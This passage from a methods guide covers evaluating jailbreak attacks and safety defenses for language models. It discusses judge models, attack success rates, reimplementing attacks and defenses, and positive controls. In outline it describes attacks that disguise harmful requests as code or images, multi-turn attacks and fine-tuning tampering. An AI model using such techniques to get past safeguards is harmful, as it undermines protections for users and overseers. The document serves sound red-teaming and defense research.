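The definition of harm probably explains this. All 12 prompts describe a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the behavior. That fits a request for instructions, but it is unclear whether a song lyric or a close paraphrase of a novel is "actionable information". Small differences in wording can then change the verdict. Anyone testing a defense on HarmBench should report copyright requests separately, or leave them out if the defense was never meant to prevent copyright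 violations.

The experiment had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording is right. The true rate for DeepSeek V3 could be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range. The experiment gives no reason to prefer a middle value or the wording that most prompts agree with. To settle the question, people would have to label the answers on which the prompts disagree.

When Zhang repeated the test with three judge models, average agreement between rankings fell to 0.74. That drop can't be attributed to the judge models alone, because different models received different wordings. For instance, GLM-5 gave the highest rates, but it was given only the third wording of each prompt, which had also produced high rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

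### Verdicts that the code can't read

Software must convert a prompted judge's reply into a yes or no. In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the replies did not have the required format, and the main analysis left them out. Counting them as harmful instead of harmless would raise the overall rate of harmful verdicts by 4.6 percentage points. If unreadable replies are equally common for the defended and undefended models, this choice has little effect on the comparison. But a defense that makes answers incoherent may also make more verdicts unreadable, and the rule for handling them then changes the defense's measured effect.

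Empty answers raise a similar problem. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted them as refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter returned nothing for 82% to 93% of the requests disguised as code, so the ASR was close to zero with or without a defense. The researchers therefore left those results out of their analysis. An evaluator who didn't notice the filter could have credited the defense with the low ASR.

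### Two failures to look for

A judge that detects refusals by searching for listed phrases can fail because of punctuation. If its list contains "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, it will miss the same words with a curly one and count the refusal as a successful attack. This happened in Niloy and Rahaman's study. The error can also bias a comparison, because models differ in which apostrophe they use, and a defense with its own refusal message may use a different one from the model. Converting all quotation marks and apostrophes to one form before the search fixes the problem. Reading 20 of the supposed successes would usually reveal it.

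Using a guard classifier to score answers is the other mistake. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hide a harmful request in a programming task, and found that a guard classifier could flag an answer for repeating the request even when the model had added nothing harmful. On these attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) it measured differed by up to 40 percentage points from the ASR measured by GPT-5 mini with HarmBench's instructions. It was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so a fixed correction could not have made the guard classifier's results accurate.

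They used GPT-5 mini as the judge for their main results after comparing its labels with their own on 100 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 out of a possible 1. They acknowledge that those answers came from an earlier version of their experiment and included none from the repeated attacks they mainly studied.

Guard classifiers can be accurate judges. On the original answers in *Know Thy Judge*, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were right 93% and 92% of the time, compared with 83% for HarmBench's trained judge. But those results are weak evidence of how well guard classifiers judge answers that repeat an encoded request or contain half-finished code. A guard classifier is a reasonable choice only if it has done well on the kind of answers the attack produces.

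### Choosing, validating and reporting a judge

To reproduce a published result, a researcher should start with the original judge, even if better ones exist, so that a change of judge can't cause a gap between the new result and the published one. A second judge, better suited to the attack, can then score the same answers. This second judge should differ from any judge that the attack uses to improve its prompts or that the defense uses internally.

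The judge's definition of success also has to fit the safety claim. If the claim is that the model refuses harmful requests, the judge should count any attempt to comply, even an incompetent one. If the claim is that attackers can't get useful help, the judge should consider whether the answer is specific and complete. Many apparent disagreements between judges come from confusing whether the model tried to comply with whether its answer was useful.

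Validation requires human labels for answers from both the defended and the undefended model. The labelers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. For each model, the researcher can draw random samples of flagged and unflagged answers and calculate:

estimated true ASR = observed ASR × harmful share of flagged answers + (1 − observed ASR) × harmful share of unflagged answers

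This estimate includes the harmful answers that the judge missed, which multiplying by precision leaves out. In the example with an observed ASR of 31.5%, about 29% of the flagged answers and 1.5% of the unflagged ones are harmful, which gives the true ASR of 10%. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers per model, comparing two models takes 400 labels. Most of the unflagged answers will be plain refusals, which people can label quickly. Samples of this size leave some error, but they are enough to reveal a judge that treats the two models very differently.

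This formula works for single answers. When a request counts as a success if any one of many attempts succeeds, the labelers should check whether each successful request has at least one truly harmful answer, looking at several flagged answers if the first is harmless. They should also check a sample of the requests with no flagged answers.

JudgeZoo, AdversariaLLM's companion package, makes it easier to compare judges, and researchers can use it without the rest of the library. They can score the same saved answers with several of its judges to see how much a result depends on the choice of judge. Using the package also avoids the errors that writing new code for each judge could introduce. The comparison can't show which judge is right, so researchers still need human labels. For prompted judges, they also have to check that the underlying model is the one the original evaluation used.

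The name of a judge is not enough for someone else to repeat an evaluation. "HarmBench judge" can mean the trained Llama 2 model or the same criteria applied by GPT-5 nano, and "StrongREJECT" can mean either of its two versions. A report should therefore include:

- the judge model and its exact version, the full instructions and the temperature
- the cutoff that turns a score into a success, and whether partial compliance counts
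- the text that the judge receives, including whether it sees the original request or the attacker's version, and whether it sees the model's reasoning
- any limit on the length of that text
- the treatment of empty answers and unreadable verdicts
- the error rates against human labels, separately for the defended and undefended models

The limit on the judge's input length is easy to overlook. Zhang, Guan and colleagues let models write up to 16,384 tokens, but their main judge's input was cut off at 2,048, so it could not have detected harmful content late in a long answer. Saving every answer with its verdict lets others find such problems and apply a better judge later without rerunning the attack.

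## Checking a reimplementation and reporting the result

When a port's attack success rate (ASR) differs from the published one, a researcher can narrow down the causes by working in this order:

1. Write down what the port has to do.
2. Compare the finished code with the paper line by line.
3. Run a positive control, a test that a correct port must pass.
4. Test the author checkpoint beside the port.
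5. Change one component at a time to explain any remaining gap.
6. Report the result with all known differences.

### Writing the specification first

A specification lists the defense's loss, training loop, data, hyperparameters, starting weights, prompt format and decoding settings, with a source for each. It also records conflicts, such as the two reference models in the TAR paper, and how the reimplementer resolved them. Reimplementers who write the specification before seeing any results can't resolve these conflicts in whatever way gives the expected number.

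Fang and colleagues follow this order in Jailbreak Foundry, their system for rebuilding attacks. One language model writes a detailed plan from the paper, a second writes code from the plan, and a third audits the code. The system consults the attack's original code, where it exists, only for details the plan leaves open. When Fang and colleagues swapped in a different planning model, the ASR of GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. With no plan, it was 94%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a bad plan can hurt a reimplementation more than having no plan, presumably because the coding model follows the plan and the auditing model checks the code against it.

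### Comparing the code line by line

Jailbreak Foundry's auditor accepts a port only if every step, prompt, default value and retry rule in the plan has a counterpart in the code, and the code adds nothing that changes behavior. It reads the code without running it, so a separate short test checks that the program works. In a small experiment with three attacks, removing the auditor lowered every attack's success rate, by 2 to 16 points.

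A port with a higher ASR can be further from the published result. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and places them in a scenario, had a published ASR of 58.9%. The port reached 72.4% with the auditor and 56.0% without it, so the unaudited version came closer. But Fang and colleagues compared the audited port with the original code by hand, found the core method intact, and gave it 13 points out of 16. One difference was that the port fixed the temperature at 0.5, while the original draws a new value for each call. A port needs both a code comparison and an ASR comparison, because either can match when the other doesn't.

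The original code also fills in details that papers leave out. For five attacks, ports written from the paper alone had an average ASR of 66.5%, below the published average of 77.0%. Ports that also drew on the code averaged 86.3%. That excess over the published average isn't typical, because Fang and colleagues chose some of these attacks for having ports that exceeded the published rates. But the GTA paper left out enough that a port written from it alone reached only about 51%, against a published 100%.

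### The July 2026 audit

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a pre-submission audit of the study's own code. The study tests guard classifiers against eleven attacks that disguise a request, for example as code or as text inside an image. Its defense is a preprocessor that transcribes and decodes the input before passing it to the guard.

The researchers found that their implementations of four attacks and two baseline defenses differed from the papers describing them. Both baselines, ECSO and SemanticSmooth, had also been receiving the harmful request in plain language, which a real defender facing a disguised request would not have. The researchers corrected all six implementations and repeated 76 measurements, each on 100 requests. Of the 36 affected comparisons, 35 were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

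Two claims changed in strength. The preprocessor's own benefit was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On one model guarded by Llama Guard 3, the preprocessor now significantly raised ASR, from 66% to 78%, whereas the old data had shown no significant change.

The audit is evidence that some deviations matter little. Even removing the plain-language request from the two baselines changed their ASR by only −4 to +7 points. But each rate has a margin of 8 to 10 points either way, so rates that are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ. The study also counts a request as a success if any of the eleven attacks works, and only two of those attacks needed correction, which makes the measured change smaller.

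The statistical result nevertheless depends heavily on CodeAttack, one of the corrected attacks. None of ten comparisons shows a significant benefit from the preprocessor when CodeAttack is included, but nine do when it is excluded. The port of a single attack can therefore determine whether a result is statistically significant, even when most totals barely change.

Reading code does not reveal every fault. The researchers inspected the stored prompts and found that a helper model meant to translate requests into classical Chinese had refused 26 times out of 100, and that the software had stored those refusals as attack prompts. They estimate that leaving out the translation attack altogether would change the combined ASR by at most 6 points.

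### Positive controls in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran a control for each of the seven defenses they ported. The table gives StrongREJECT scores unless marked otherwise, and each arrow goes from the undefended model's score to the defended model's.

| Port | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine | Published result with 10% harmful fine-tuning data | 7% harmful answers (published: 14.97%) |
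| SDD | Published experiment with 10, 50 and 100 examples | Same pattern, different numbers |
| TAR | Five attacks from the TAR paper | 0.760 → 0.717 |
| Booster | Fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B | 0.18 → 0.03 |
| CTRL | Fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 → 0.37 |
| CRL | GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASR 15% → 5% |
| RSN-Tune | Fine-tuning on harmless data | No benefit from the port or the original code |

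The T-Vaccine port gave less than half the published rate of harmful answers, which is a mismatch even though it favors the defense. The attacked model's accuracy on the user's task was 91.2%, close to the published 92.4%, so the fine-tuning seems to have worked. Hossain and colleagues copied most of the code from the original, which makes a large coding difference less likely. A different judge, different test questions or chance could explain the gap. Their notes don't include the rate of harmful answers without the defense in the same setup. If that rate was also lower than in the paper, the defense's measured effect might still match the published one.

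SDD roughly matched the published result, but only after a change to its learning rate. Its control supports the direction of the published effect but not its size.

RSN-Tune finds neurons that respond to harmful requests and trains only those to produce refusals, so that later fine-tuning on harmless data does less damage. The port and the original code both showed no benefit, so the result can be explained without a porting error. The method may not work in these conditions, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a benefit. Either way, the port has not passed a positive control, because a port that did nothing would have produced the same result.

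The controls for Booster, CTRL and CRL show that the ports have an effect, but an incomplete port could also pass them. In the CRL paper's tests, versions with parts of the loss removed still cut GCG's success rate sharply. A stricter control would be to repeat a published comparison between the full method and a reduced version, because an incomplete port would probably fail that control.

### Setting a pass mark

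The researcher should decide in advance how closely the port must match the original. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example from ordinary model training. The researchers repeated the final training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, and registered two criteria before comparing the results. First, the correlation between their model's vulnerability on each prompt and that of Ai2's model could be at most 0.05 lower than the correlation between two of their own training runs. Second, refusal rates on seven sources of prompts had to be within 3 percentage points of those of Ai2's model.

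In the first check, all seven refusal rates passed, but the correlation was too low. The rebuilt model refused about as often as the original, but the two differed more than expected in which prompts they failed to refuse. Two implementations of a defense can likewise have the same attack success rate even if different requests get through, so researchers should also compare a port's results with the original's request by request.

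Another check started from a different published version of the base model. On one source, the refusal rate was 5.2 points below Ai2's, which is outside the 3-point limit, but two of the researchers' own runs differed by 5.6 points on that same source. A 3-point limit can therefore reject a faithful port. Setting a reasonable limit takes at least two training runs with different seeds, and preferably more.

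### Thirty rebuilt attacks with a mean gap near zero

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 22 of the 30 attacks with the original code and the other eight from the papers alone. The mean gap from the published ASR was only +0.26 percentage points, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points.

The mean gap is close to zero because large positive and negative errors cancel. Fourteen ports came out too high, 14 too low and two exactly right. The gap was more than 5 points for 12 attacks and more than 10 for six. Someone using a single port can therefore expect an error of around 6 points, even though the mean gap is only about a quarter of a point. For three attacks, the printed gap doesn't equal the difference between the two printed rates. Recalculating from the rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.

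An exact match can also be weak evidence that a port is faithful. GTA's port matched its published ASR of 100%, but a port stronger than the original would have reached 100% too.

Jailbreak Foundry also repairs errors in only one direction. A port gets an extra round of repair if its ASR is more than 10 points below the published one, and the system keeps the new version if it scores at least as high as the old. Six ports got this extra round, but four others whose ASR was more than 10 points above the published one did not.

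Repairing only the ports that fall short biases the mean gap upward. Suppose four ports miss by −15, −5, +5 and +15 points, so the mean gap is zero. Perfectly repairing only the −15 port raises the mean to +3.75. In Jailbreak Foundry, repairs to six ports raised their average gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the mean over all 30 attacks would have been between about −1.5 and −2 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. That is still small, but the mean of +0.26 partly reflects the repair rule. A fair rule would investigate large gaps in both directions.

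Someone who rechecks a ported defense only when it protects less than the published version will find bugs that weaken the defense and miss bugs that exaggerate its effect. This would usually bias the results in the defense's favor. For example, they would accept a result like the T-Vaccine port's 7% without rechecking the code.

### What carries over from attacks to defenses

The written plan, the line-by-line audit and the two-sided check apply equally to defenses, but the +0.26-point figure does not, because Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt text attacks. Those attacks need no access to a model's gradients, which excludes GCG. Fang and colleagues leave automatically rebuilding defenses to future work, and the kinds they mention, such as input filters and policy prompts, all work at inference time.

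Defenses are also harder to check than attacks. A bug in an attack usually lowers ASR, so a high ASR is some evidence that the port works, provided the judge is accurate. A low ASR is much weaker evidence that a defense port works, because a broken model, a garbled prompt or a weak attack can also cause it. Checking a defense port therefore requires running an undefended model through the same pipeline and testing whether the defended model is still useful. Training-based defenses also require several training seeds, which most attacks don't need because they involve no training.

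### Author checkpoints beside ports

When a port does badly, testing the author checkpoint with the same attack and judge helps tell a bad port from a weak defense. In TamperBench, the CRL port did about as badly against tampering as the author checkpoint, with an average StrongREJECT score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The checkpoint's MMLU-Pro score was about the same as the undefended model's, so damage to the model can't explain the failure. Most likely, CRL does not protect against these attacks.

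For TAR, the checkpoint gave much more protection than the port, so the port's result alone is poor evidence against the method. But the checkpoint had also lost much of its capability, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with the undefended model's 45%. Part of this loss came from formatting, because 22% of its answers didn't give an option's letter as instructed. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was real. The TAR paper also reported a drop, from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an easier test.

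The difference between the port and the checkpoint may have explanations other than a bad port or a weak defense. Hossain and colleagues name only CTRL and T-Vaccine as ports that substantially reduced the Llama models' abilities, so the TAR port probably reduced them less than the checkpoint did. It may have given less protection for the same reason. Training several versions of the port and comparing the checkpoint with an equally capable one would test this.

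A paper's released checkpoint can also be faulty or unusual. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and stop harmful answers. The released probe for Mistral-7B had a reported success rate of 82%, but it stopped only 12% of 40 attacks when the researchers tested it again. A probe retrained on the original 90 examples stopped 80%. Someone who tested only the released weights would have wrongly concluded that the method failed. The retest used newer software versions, which may have caused the released probe's poor result.

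A released checkpoint can also perform better than a model retrained with the same method. In *AnchorRep* (2026), the public circuit-breaker checkpoint scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.44 for the undefended model. A version retrained with the official recipe scored 0.18 below the undefended model. The researchers did not determine the cause and used the retrained version in their main comparison. That choice is defensible, but they made it after seeing a surprising result, so it was important that they also published the checkpoint's score.

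Some defenses have neither a checkpoint nor public code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded one such method, ReCon, from their comparison. They argue that if their reconstruction did badly, nobody could tell whether the failure came from ReCon or from the reconstruction. Their caution is reasonable for a ranking of defenses. A clearly labeled reconstruction could still be useful in a separate experiment, especially if it worked, because success would show that the published description is enough to build an effective defense.

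### Changing one component at a time

If a gap remains, the researcher can start from the original setup and replace one component at a time, such as the defense code, template, attack or judge. The researcher has to rerun the original setup alongside each change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reran theirs when they tested different wordings of their preprocessor's prompts, because separate runs of the same setup had differed by as much as 11 points.

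It is easy to change two things at once by accident. The same researchers replaced a set of harmless test questions with a more balanced one, and a text-only guard then blocked 74% of the harmless images. The new files had each question in the text field as well as in the image, while the old files had it only in the image. When the researchers removed the text, the guard blocked none, so the blocking came from the change in input format rather than from the new questions.

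Changing one component at a time measures each effect only around a single starting point. Beyer and colleagues varied their GCG setup this way, which cannot show whether two changes together do more than their separate effects suggest. Testing two components in all four combinations can. In this invented example, the figures are ASRs for a defended model:

| | Authors' judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
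| Authors' code | 5% | 15% |
| Port | 12% | 30% |

Someone who compares only the published 5% with the new 30% sees a gap of 25 points. With the authors' judge, switching to the port adds 7 points. With the authors' code, switching to the new judge adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the port would have an ASR of 22% with the new judge. The remaining 8 points are the interaction:

30 − 12 − 15 + 5 = 8

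An interaction like this could arise if the port makes the model write longer, vaguer answers that the new judge often misclassifies as harmful. The port could also produce more harmful answers that only the new judge detects. Human labels would distinguish the two explanations. The interaction also depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. The port multiplies ASR by 2.4 with the authors' judge and by 2 with the new one, so its relative effect is slightly smaller with the new judge.

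With 100 requests and independent answers in each cell, the interaction would have a margin of error of about ±14 points, so an 8-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Scoring the same saved answers with both judges usually reduces this margin and avoids generating a second set of answers.

The four defended rates still don't show how well the defense works. Suppose the undefended ASR is 60% with the authors' judge and 75% with the new one. The defense's measured effects are then:

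| | Authors' judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' code | 55 pp | 60 pp |
| Port | 48 pp | 45 pp |

With the new judge, the measured effect of the authors' code grew by 5 points, even though its defended ASR rose from 5% to 15%, because the undefended ASR rose more. If the undefended ASR with the new judge were only 30%, the port would have no measured effect. When the port also uses its own template or attack code, the undefended model has to run through both pipelines.

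TamperBench scores the TAR checkpoint with both StrongREJECT judges but the port with only the prompted one. Scoring the port's saved answers with the trained judge would supply the last of the four combinations.

### What to report

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which studies how defenses wear off during continued fine-tuning, describes well where its defended models came from. It uses the original authors' code with compatibility changes and states that all the defended models share one training seed. It calls one method an adaptation because the researchers moved it from removing hazardous knowledge to general safety training. It also discloses that some defenses were tuned on the same test questions used in its results, so those scores don't independently measure usefulness. These details let readers judge which results apply to the published methods and which apply only to the versions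 tested.

A report on a rebuilt defense should include:

- **Origin:** whether the model is an author checkpoint, a port or an adaptation, with the exact code version and starting weights
- **Deviations:** every known difference from the paper, including changed hyperparameters, and the reason for each
- **Positive control:** the published result, the pass mark set in advance and the outcome, even if the port failed
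- **Repairs:** what changed after the first results, and whether results that looked too good got the same scrutiny
- **Setup:** the requests, chat template, decoding settings, weight precision, attack budget and full judge configuration
- **Rates:** undefended and defended ASR from the same pipeline, with the number of requests and the margins of error
- **Variation:** the number of training seeds and attack seeds, with the result for each
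- **Side effects:** usefulness and over-refusal before any attack
- **Attribution:** results from changing one component at a time, and any gap that remains unexplained
- **Files:** the code, prompts, answers and verdicts, with access limits where the content is hazardous
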